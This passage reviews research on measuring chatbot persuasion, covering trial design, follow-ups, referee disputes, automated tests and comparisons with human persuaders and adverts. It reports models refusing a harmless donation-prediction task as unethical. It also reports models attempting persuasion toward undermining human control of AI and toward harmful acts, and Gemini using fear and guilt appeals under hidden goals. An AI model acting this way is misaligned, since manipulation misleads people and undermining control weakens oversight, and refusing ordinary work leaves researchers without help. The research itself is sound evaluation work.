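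Comparisons with human persuaders need the most care. In the 2026 studies, software matched each participant with a chatbot or a person in real time and didn't disclose which. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-written text, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. Even so, champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. An unadjusted comparison therefore mixes the effect of argument quality with the effect of delivery speed.

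To separate the two, the researchers added a group whose chatbot had to write at a debater's pace, with delays of around 92 seconds and messages of about 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the chatbot's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If the chatbot has averaged 61 words by the halfway point, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. The longer early messages and shorter later ones then average out to the debaters' 51 words, although individual conversations can still be far from that average.

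### People who never have the conversation

Nearly everyone assigned to a chatbot in a paid survey talks to it, but outside paid surveys many people ignore the invitation. Suppose a charity picks 1,000 of its 2,000 supporters at random and invites them to talk to a chatbot, and 400 accept. Over the next month, 140 of the 1,000 invited supporters donate (14%), compared with 120 of the 1,000 who weren't invited (12%).

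The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone the charity invited with everyone it did not, whether or not they talked to the chatbot. Here it is 14 − 12 = 2 percentage points. The charity needs this figure to decide whether to send more invitations, because some future supporters will ignore them too.

Comparing only the people who had the conversation with the whole uninvited group discards the random assignment. Suppose that 92 of the 400 who talked to the chatbot donated, or 23%, which is 11 points above the uninvited group. Only 48 of the 600 who ignored the invitation donated, or 8%. Supporters who agree to talk to a charity's chatbot are probably keener than average, so the 11-point gap reflects their enthusiasm as well as any effect of the chatbot.

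A better estimate divides the intention-to-treat effect by the share of people reached:

effect among people reached = 2 points / 0.40 = 5 points

The invited group made 20 more donations than the uninvited group. If the invitation did nothing for the 600 who ignored it, all 20 came from the 400 who had the conversation, an effect of 5 percentage points. But the invitation itself may have reminded people to give. If six of the extra donations came from people who read it and never opened the chat, only 14 came from the 400, and the effect drops to 3.5 points. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the uninvited group found the chatbot another way. Even a sound estimate applies only to the kind of people who accept the invitation, because the experiment didn't measure how the other 600 would have reacted to a conversation.

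The 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues analysed only conversations that took place and ended with a rating, so they did not use an intention-to-treat analysis in this sense. Some participants assigned to a human persuader did not get one because nobody was free, but the researchers checked that these failed matches had not changed who ended up in the analysis. The results apply to people who had a conversation, which makes them suitable for comparing persuaders, but they would overstate what a campaign could achieve by sending out links.

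### Actions and lasting effects

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so some researchers measure what people do with money. In the last of the 2026 studies, participants received a £1 bonus after the conversation and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The outcome was the percentage of the bonus donated, so an effect of one percentage point meant an extra penny per person. The researchers couldn't measure donations before the conversation without asking for money twice, so they adjusted for how much participants had supported the charity and how willing they had been to give beforehand.

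If the average donation rises from 30p to 40p, more people may have given something, or the same people may have given more. The researchers therefore also reported the share of people who donated and the average gift among donors. The average among donors is harder to interpret, because a persuasive chatbot may lower it by bringing in reluctant donors who give small amounts.

To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers have to compare the original and later effects in the same people, because those who return for a follow-up may differ from those who don't. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three studies for new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier follow-up, by the 2025 team, had found that between 36% and 42% of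 GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results are consistent with a steady decline, but they can't be treated as points on a single curve because the studies used different models, issues and participants.

### Dropout, flexible analysis and obliging answers

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but people dropping out afterwards can make them less comparable. Excluding people before assignment, as the 2025 team did with its writing test, does not bias the comparison. But if a pushy chatbot drives away the people who most strongly oppose its position before the second rating, those who remain will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind.

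Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left the 2025 experiments after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated their analysis on the assumption that everyone who left had kept their first opinion, and the main results held. In two of the 2026 team's studies, more people dropped out when they talked to a human than when they talked to a chatbot, so the team used a method called Lee bounds. If 96% of the chatbot group and 92% of the human group finish, the researchers remove about 4% of the chatbot group's ratings, cutting the highest in one calculation and the lowest in another. The true difference should lie between the two results, provided that talking to a chatbot never makes anyone more likely to leave. In the 2026 studies, the chatbots still did better than the humans at the lower bound.

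Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many analyses and reporting only those that give the result they hoped for. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by publishing the outcome they will measure and the analysis they will run before they collect data. Both teams preregistered their experiments, except for the 2026 follow-up, and the 2025 team marked which of its analyses it had planned in advance. A preregistered study can still have a poor control group or a badly worded question.

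Participants may also give the answers that researchers seem to want. After ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a policy, they can easily guess which way their second rating is supposed to go. A control conversation doesn't remove this problem, because people who chat about an unrelated subject have much less reason to guess that a particular answer is expected. Rand and colleagues disguised their aim by telling participants that they wanted to see how people and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. Using real donations also helps, because participants then have to give up money to please the researchers, though not much when the maximum is £1.

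Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only being agreeable would not still hold the new opinion months later. The 1.9 points left at the follow-up are therefore good evidence of real persuasion, but they don't show how much of the other 11 points was persuasion that wore off and how much was politeness.

### What the referees of the voter study asked

*Nature* published the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* with the authors' replies. Several objections concerned the main measure, a scale on which 0 meant Harris and 100 meant Trump. Two referees who signed their reports, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that a score of 50 could mean liking both candidates equally or caring about neither. Another referee asked whether it mattered if a committed supporter slipped from 100 to 98. In reply to both points, the authors cited a separate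 question about how people would vote, which included other candidates and the option of not voting. The effects on that question were similar in size.

Many participants had also started at 0 or 100, and someone who already gives a candidate the maximum can't move up. Nai and Vargiu suggested an analysis without these people. The paper instead reported each candidate's supporters and opponents separately, since opponents had plenty of room to move.

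The researchers had concluded that the chatbot persuaded people politely and with facts, but the referees objected that it had been told to be polite and factual. The researchers then ran a new experiment in Poland in which one group's chatbot received no advice on how to persuade, and it used much the same methods. To find out whether facts caused the persuasion or merely accompanied it, they also forbade some chatbots to use facts, both in Poland and in a new experiment in Canada. One referee found this instruction so confusing that the researchers had to supply sample replies. Without facts, the chatbot had turned to stories and metaphors, so the experiment compares facts with storytelling and doesn't show what happens when a chatbot simply has fewer facts.

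The referees also found a flaw that the authors could not fix afterwards. In the American experiment, the chatbot was instructed both to win over the other side's supporters and to make them less likely to vote. The authors conceded that these aims might have muddled the message and weakened the effect, and they dropped the second aim in Canada.

The longest dispute was about statistics. One referee counted more than 40 models of outcomes in the supplement. If a researcher runs 40 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The authors at first replied that they had preregistered only one or two main outcomes per experiment. They also noted, correctly, that corrections for multiple tests affect which results count as significant, not how large the effects are. When the referee insisted,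 they added the corrections and labelled the unplanned analyses exploratory. One secondary result, a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelic drugs, was no longer significant, and they deleted their comment on it.

Two objections led only to new caveats in the article. The first was that people who agree to chat with an AI in a survey may be more open to persuasion than voters whom a campaign has to coax into a chat. The second was that the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether or how they voted. This was deliberate, and they explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid influencing the election result.

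### Do trials measure the right thing?

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, question how much randomised trials can explain. They accept that a trial can detect whether a chatbot changes minds, but argue that researchers have reduced persuasion to a message producing a short-term change of attitude. They would also study what people do after the conversation, whether they check what the chatbot told them, and how their beliefs develop over time.

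They argue partly that the treatment in these trials isn't fixed. They examined transcripts from a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One short set of instructions produced about 1.4 million words, and every conversation was different. When beliefs changed, the cause could have been the instructions, the model, or how a participant steered the conversation.

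Wardle and colleagues also say that experimenters seldom ask participants beforehand what they think they are talking to. Some people may see a chatbot as an expert and others as a mouthpiece for its makers, and the same words will affect them differently. In the DebunkBot transcripts, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Others became angry, and Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may have strengthened these participants' beliefs.

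The experimenters best answer these objections through the design of their studies. The follow-ups and the donation study measure more than short-term attitudes, although a second questionnaire ten months later reveals little about what happened in between. A trial doesn't need identical conversations, because it measures the average effect of giving people a certain chatbot with certain instructions. A trial of psychotherapy likewise doesn't require every therapist to say the same words. The 2025 team also randomised the model and chose among eight sets of instructions, so it could trace differences in persuasion to those choices, but not to particular sentences.

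Rand and colleagues partly measured what people think of chatbots. Before the conversation, they asked people how much they trusted AI, and in unplanned analyses they found larger effects among those who trusted it more. In Canada and Poland they also asked whether people regularly used chatbots, but regular use made no reliable difference to the effect. These questions are much cruder than the interviews that Wardle and colleagues have in mind.

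It is harder for a trial to show whether the chatbot hardened the beliefs of angry participants. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that 80% of people moved 15 points towards the chatbot's position and 20% moved 10 points away from it. Counting the people whose ratings fell can't distinguish these cases, because some ratings also fall in the control group. Transcripts can show who resisted and what reasons they gave. But an angry reply doesn't prove that the chatbot hardened someone's belief, since that person might have given the same rating without the conversation.

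## Can persuasiveness be measured without human participants?

Controlled trials need hundreds or thousands of paid participants, and researchers can't ethically run them on some topics, such as whether a chatbot could recruit someone to a terrorist group. Automated tests are cheaper and don't have this ethical limit, but they often measure either a model's willingness to persuade (how often it tries) or perceived persuasiveness (how convincing a text seems to a reader or another model). A model can score highly on both without changing what anyone thinks or does.

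| Test | Input | Output | Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the winning argument | Two replies to the same post | The more persuasive reply | Share of pairs correct | How far anyone's opinion moved |
| Predicting a donation | The persuader's messages | An amount in dollars | Size of the error | What the person would have given anyway |
| Rating by a judge model | A message or conversation | A number, such as 1 to 10 | That number | Whether any reader changed their mind |
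| Simulated persuadee | A conversation between two models | The simulated user's belief or action | Change in belief, or share who comply | Whether people would react the same way |
| Attempt test | A topic and an instruction to persuade | An attempt, a refusal or neither | Share of attempts | Whether the attempt would work |

### Picking the winning argument

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a mark called a delta. The Winning Arguments dataset pairs each of 4,263 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply on the same subject, and a program has to predict which one earned the delta. The deltas come from real people who reported changing their minds, but these people had asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most.

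One method is to show a language model two replies and ask which is more persuasive. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* found that the order of the replies affected the answer more than their content did. Four models chose the winning reply 78% to 85% of the time when it came second, but only 31% to 38% of the time when it came first. When the order was random, they were right 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

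The researchers therefore developed Multi-Strategy Persuasion Scoring, which examines each reply separately:

1. The model receives the original post, one reply and the definition of one strategy. It writes an analysis of the reply's strengths and weaknesses and of whether the reply uses that strategy. It repeats this for all six strategies: attacking someone's reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to action and manipulative wording.
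2. A second prompt gives the model each analysis and asks it to score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 10. Each reply therefore gets six scores.
3. The simple version averages the six scores and picks the reply with the higher average. If there is a tie, a language model rewords the replies and the process starts again.
4. The trained version also calculates the variance and entropy of the scores, which describe how evenly they are spread. With the average, this gives nine numbers per reply. A small neural network, trained on pairs with known winners, uses all 18 numbers to choose between two replies.

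Suppose that one reply scores 6 for every strategy and another scores 9, 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 6, so the simple version can't separate them. But their variances are 0 and 9. To calculate entropy, the method divides each score by the total to get a share pᵢ, then computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The result is 1.79 for the even reply and 1.66 for the uneven one. The network can learn whether winning replies tend to be more even or more uneven.

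With the second prompt, each score is a rating of how persuasive the reply is, not how strongly it uses the strategy. The six scores are therefore closer to six opinions on the same question, each formed after a different analysis, than to measurements of six separate strategies.

The researchers tested the trained version on three datasets. The table reports R², which compares the method's errors with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over that guess.

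| Dataset | Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning Arguments | Pick the reply that earned the delta | 61.3% to 64.5% correct, depending on the model | 59.0% to 62.0% when the models read the post and gave one overall score |
| Anthropic's persuasion data | Predict a reader's agreement, from 1 to 7, after an argument | R² of 0.81 | R² of 0.72 when OpenAI's o3 model predicted it directly |
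| PersuasionForGood | Predict the donation | R² of −0.19 | R² of 0 for guessing the average |

On Winning Arguments, every model did 1 to 6 percentage points better with the method than with a single score. These gains are modest given a margin of error of about 3 points on the 807 test pairs, and the best version still got more than a third of the pairs wrong.

The result of 0.81 on Anthropic's data is much weaker than it looks, because the network received the reader's rating from before the argument. People who agree with a claim beforehand usually still agree with it afterwards, so a program that repeated the first rating might also have scored well. The researchers did not report that comparison, so the 0.81 doesn't show how much analysing the argument contributed.

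They also checked the scores against human labels of the strategies in 536 news articles. The method matched the labels better than a direct question (an F1 score of 0.72 against 0.66), but the labels only show whether an article uses a strategy, not whether it convinced anyone. For manipulative wording, three of the four models did best with a cut-off of 0. The scale starts at 1, so that cut-off labels every article as manipulative.

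### Predicting a donation

For PersuasionForGood, the collection of charity conversations, the models were given only the persuader's messages, so they couldn't read the donation amount in the persuadee's replies. They often refused the task, on the grounds that predicting the result of a persuasive appeal was unethical, until the researchers explained that the money was for charity. When the prompt mentioned that donations ranged from $0 to $700, the models' predictions were far too high, off by more than $60 on average. Without that sentence, they were still off by $16 to $18.

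Multi-Strategy Persuasion Scoring reduced the typical error (root mean square) to $4.63. This is much smaller than the error of the models' own guesses, but the R² of −0.19 implies that guessing the average donation every time would have been more accurate, with an error of about $4.24. The scores therefore did not help to predict who would give more. Petrova and colleagues had likewise found that the persuader's strategies were of little use in predicting donations.

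Even a perfect prediction would not measure persuasion, because persuaders adapt their messages to people who already want to give.

### Language models as judges

Language models can be good at identifying what a text argues. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), GPT-5 correctly identified which side the chatbot had taken in all 50 simulated conversations.

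Rating the strength of persuasion is harder than detecting it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, told models to persuade at a randomly chosen intensity and asked a judge model to identify the level. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time when it only had to decide whether a message was an attempt to persuade. With 100 levels to choose from, it was right 2% of the time and often answered 85 regardless of the true level. The test is harsh because answering 84 instead of 85 counts as wrong, and the models writing the messages may not have produced 100 distinguishable levels. Still, the result gives little reason to trust small differences in a judge's scores, such as 82 for one chatbot and 85 for another.

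Model judges also respond to different features of an argument than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' reactions with those of posters who had reported whether a reply changed their view. Both responded to the strongest cues, but people were swayed more by new content and assertive language, while models responded more to replies that stayed close to the topic and had certain surface formatting. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A developer who relied on such a judge to improve a chatbot might improve the formatting of its answers without making them more persuasive to people.

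The result also depends on the judge's instructions. All the models were harder to persuade when told to observe the exchange as an outsider than when told to play the original poster.

Judges can disagree widely. In the tests of Multi-Strategy Persuasion Scoring, o3 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 agreed little more than chance would predict when they scored replies after analysing how the replies used justification. Yet o3's scores gave the most accurate predictions of all once the neural network had learned to combine them. A judge's scores can therefore contain useful information even if the raw numbers are misleading, but researchers need data on real people to extract it.

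### Simulated persuadees

A simulated persuadee is a language model instructed to play a person who holds a certain belief. Another model tries to change that belief, and the persuadee then reports its new position or decides whether to comply. Kowal and colleagues describe two such tests from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other to say a keyword. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations cheaply, but the results apply to people only if the simulated persuadee reacts as a person would.

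The ranking of two chatbots can change with the audience: people found PersuaBot more persuasive than GPT-3.5 alone, but stubborn simulated users did not.

Replacing people with simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than with people, and they suggest that simulated users and people interact differently with the model. A simulation may therefore misrepresent the persuader as well as the person being persuaded.

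Researchers need human data from comparable conversations to check a simulation, and such data can be scarce. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that three kinds of persuasive conversation changed beliefs more than a control condition did, but the control group had only nine people. It also warns that people with weak prior opinions may respond to how credible the persuader seems rather than to the content. A simulation that matches people's reactions on an unfamiliar factual question might therefore fail on matters of taste.

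### Testing whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues avoid the problem of simulated belief change with their Attempt to Persuade Eval, which counts only how often a model tries to persuade. They argue that an attempt that fails on one person may still work on someone more vulnerable, particularly if a model repeats it thousands of times.

The tested model is instructed to convince a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. A judge model then labels whether each of the tested model's messages tries to persuade, and another model identifies refusals. The test has 600 topics in six categories, which range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as mass murder.

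The yes-or-no label is fairly reliable, matching the majority view of three human labellers 84% of the time. When the researchers tried other models as the judge and the simulated user, GPT-4o's attempt rate on clearly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%. The test can therefore distinguish a model that nearly always complies from one that nearly always refuses, but a ten-point gap between two models may come from the choice of judge.

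The original experiments revealed a gap in the models' safety training. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts.

Inspect Evals' *APE* is a packaged version of the test that anyone can run. It uses only the yes-or-no label. The main score is the share of attempts in the model's first reply. A run in March 2026 gave these rates:

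| Model | Clearly harmful acts | Undermining human control | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 93% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 20% | 13% |

In February, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on clearly harmful topics, but they refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracies and on undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those about mass murder and child sexual abuse. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried to persuade on 35% of the clearly harmful topics.

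Gemini's rate depended heavily on the setup. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exchange as a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When the model was set to reason at length before answering, the rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. Rates also rose and fell sharply from one Gemini release to the next, so results for one version don't reliably predict results for the next.

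### What AI companies measure

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. The company tracks whether someone could use a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause severe harm, though Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold for this exploratory.

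Google tests separately how often a model manipulates and how much it changes people's beliefs. According to Kowal and colleagues, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. They object that the average odds of a belief change roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and that the samples were too small to tell whether the increase was real.

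The later study by Akbulut and colleagues was much larger, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, a judge model searched Gemini 3 Pro's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. Both versions changed more beliefs than one-sided information cards did, but the difference between them was not statistically significant.

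At least on policy, more manipulation did not reliably mean more persuasion. People moved less towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, although, as with guilt in the charity conversations, Gemini may have used these appeals mainly on people who were already resisting. A company that relied only on the judge's count could still be wrong about which version changes more minds.

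OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests measure a model's influence on another model. In its ChangeMyView test, according to Kowal and colleagues, people judge how persuasive a text is, so it measures perceived persuasiveness.

### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* warns that human ratings may overestimate persuasion, because people give socially desirable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation.

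Eder and colleagues compared people's ratings of GPT-5's persuasiveness with changes in their opinions. In the study, 1,000 people in Britain discussed a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5 for up to five minutes. GPT-5 took a randomly assigned side. People rated it as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinion more when it disagreed with them. The study compared different sides taken by one model, so it doesn't show that the chatbots people rate highest are generally the least effective.

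People who already agree may have less room to move, although only 3% had reached the end of the scale. Part of the pattern could also arise without persuasion, because people who happen to give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. This looks like persuasion if the chatbot disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. Eder and colleagues couldn't measure this drift because every group had a one-sided conversation. The drift matters less for the overall shift of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards whichever side GPT-5 argued, because choosing the side at random should balance it out.

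Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a similar gap with financial advice. They asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with a chatbot that favoured a preset ranking, and rank them again. When the chatbot fitted its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Yet people rated the two versions about equally for trustworthiness, intelligence, correctness and answer quality, so a company that relied on these ratings would have missed the difference.

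Participants noticed some of the chatbot's influence, rating it 5.20 out of 7 on average with the tailored arguments and 4.46 without them. On the direct measures of influence, tailoring moved people's rankings towards the chatbot's but made no detectable difference to how likely they said they were to invest in each share.

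## Do chatbots persuade better than people and campaign adverts?

Until early 2025, experiments found language models and people about equally persuasive. In the largest experiments since then, chatbots have changed more minds than campaign videos, online workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. Better models are probably part of the reason. The comparisons also moved from single written messages to long typed conversations, where a chatbot can use its speed.

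### Rough parity until 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines experiments that tested language models directly against human persuaders. The researchers searched until May 2025 and found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, the language models were more persuasive by a Hedges' g of 0.02, which is a difference in standard deviations with a small correction for sample size. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, this is half a point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one point in favour of people to two points in favour of the models.

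The results varied far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between results, was 76%. This isn't surprising, because the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the topics from vaccination to trivia. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read only one message. The human persuaders didn't always converse with participants either. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which supplied two of the comparisons, participants either chatted with Claude about immigration or watched a video of a human advocate. Both changed opinions, and the researchers found no difference between their effects, either immediately or five weeks later.

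The meta-analysts tested whether the model, the topic and the use of a conversation explained the variation between results. None of these had a reliable effect by itself, but together they explained 82% of the variation. In this combined analysis, compared with people, models did better in conversations than in single messages. However, the meta-analysts estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so the close fit could be due to chance. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe.

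*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) had also found that AI and people were about equally persuasive overall, across 121 experiments with a wider range of AI communicators, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. Some individual studies already pointed to an advantage for AI. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not tied.

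### A quiz with money at stake

Many of the human persuaders in early experiments had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid their human persuaders for success. In the first of two experiments, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers privately told the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

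The second experiment used DeepSeek v3 but had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared the model with the human persuaders from the first experiment on the two types of question that both experiments included. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted.

| Persuader argued for | Claude | People | DeepSeek | People, shared question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
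| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 62.6% | 59.3% |

Claude's lead was statistically significant for both right and wrong answers. DeepSeek's was significant only for wrong answers, and the comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign quiz takers to either DeepSeek or a person.

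People who took the first quiz alone got 70.2% right, so the high figures for right answers are not mainly the result of persuasion. Compared with this group, quiz takers were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 7.8 points more accurate when a person did. They were 15.1 points less accurate when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 7.8 points less accurate when a person did.

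Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The decline was reliable only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, and remained at least 80% confident in the right answer, followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). There was no such drop with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that a chatbot can lose its advantage once people have caught it misleading them.

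### Chatbots in election campaigns

The quiz had correct answers, whereas voters choose between candidates they may already feel strongly about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the voter experiments that Rand's team published in *Nature*. In each of three elections, the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported rival candidates. The table gives the difference between the two groups after the conversation. For Canada and Poland, it covers only the chatbots with standard instructions.

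| Election | Participants in all groups | Gap in candidate preference (0 to 100) | Gap in voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | Carney 8.4 pp, Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 points | Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

Like the American voting figures discussed earlier, each gap combines the effects of two opposed chatbots. The ten-point gap in Canada therefore corresponds to roughly five points per chatbot and isn't directly comparable to a ten-point effect measured against a neutral conversation. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts, the gap fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

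The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher when the chatbot argued for legalisation than when it argued against it. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. Voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, which would help explain why American candidate preferences moved so little. But the experiments also differed in their chatbots, dates and participants.

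According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, four times the impact of video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. However, the participants in the *Nature* experiments didn't watch adverts, so the comparison relies on older studies with different people. The 3.9-point shift was also measured only among Harris's opponents, who had the most room to move. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggested toning down the paper's claim that the chatbots had beaten traditional adverts.

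How much of the American effect lasted is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues questioned participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the effect remained. Their planned analysis tested whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from where they started. It doesn't compare the randomly assigned groups, and people who changed most may have differed in other ways. A direct comparison of the groups put the remaining effect on candidate preference at 26% of the original, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They used simulations to argue that a direct comparison often misses a small but real effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that the effect vanished, but the estimate of a third is still rough.

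### Chatbots against campaign videos

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and adverts in a single experiment with 12,988 participants. They randomly assigned some to watch a 30- to 60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition, and others to discuss the policy with a chatbot that supported it. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points compared with a control group, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Even the least persuasive of the four models, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8 points.

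On the second issue, the minimum wage, the researchers had no video to compare with the chatbots because of the technical fault described earlier. The chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, more than both the original and adjusted estimates for the video (9.7 and 5.9 points). The tuition evidence is stronger because it comes from a direct comparison.

These results differ from the tie in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models, but the conversations also grew from a median of four turns to seven, which may explain part of the change. In both studies, a chat took up more of a participant's attention than a video of under a minute. The experiment can therefore show what a campaign might gain by getting someone into a conversation instead of showing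 them a video, but not which is more effective per minute.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on another 6,157 people, bringing the total to 19,145 participants and seven models. This experiment had no video group, and the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Claude had also come first in August. The gaps between neighbouring models were often small enough to be due to chance, but Claude's lead over Grok was more consistent.

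This ranking averages over two sets of instructions. Half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the other half were told to do so with information. The information prompt had been the most effective of eight strategies in the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which covered 707 political issues. Here it made no overall difference, because it affected the models differently:

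| Model | Simply told to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |

The gains for Claude and Grok are within the margin of error, while the drop for GPT is larger and appears in both experiments. The prompt could also reverse the ranking. Among the November models, GPT-5 had the largest effect when simply told to persuade and the smallest when told to use information.

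To look for a reason, the researchers had a language model rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations. GPT-5 with the plain prompt was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition. Such appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion, but the number of sources and statistics was not. As with the strategies in the charity conversations, these associations may not be causal.

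### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

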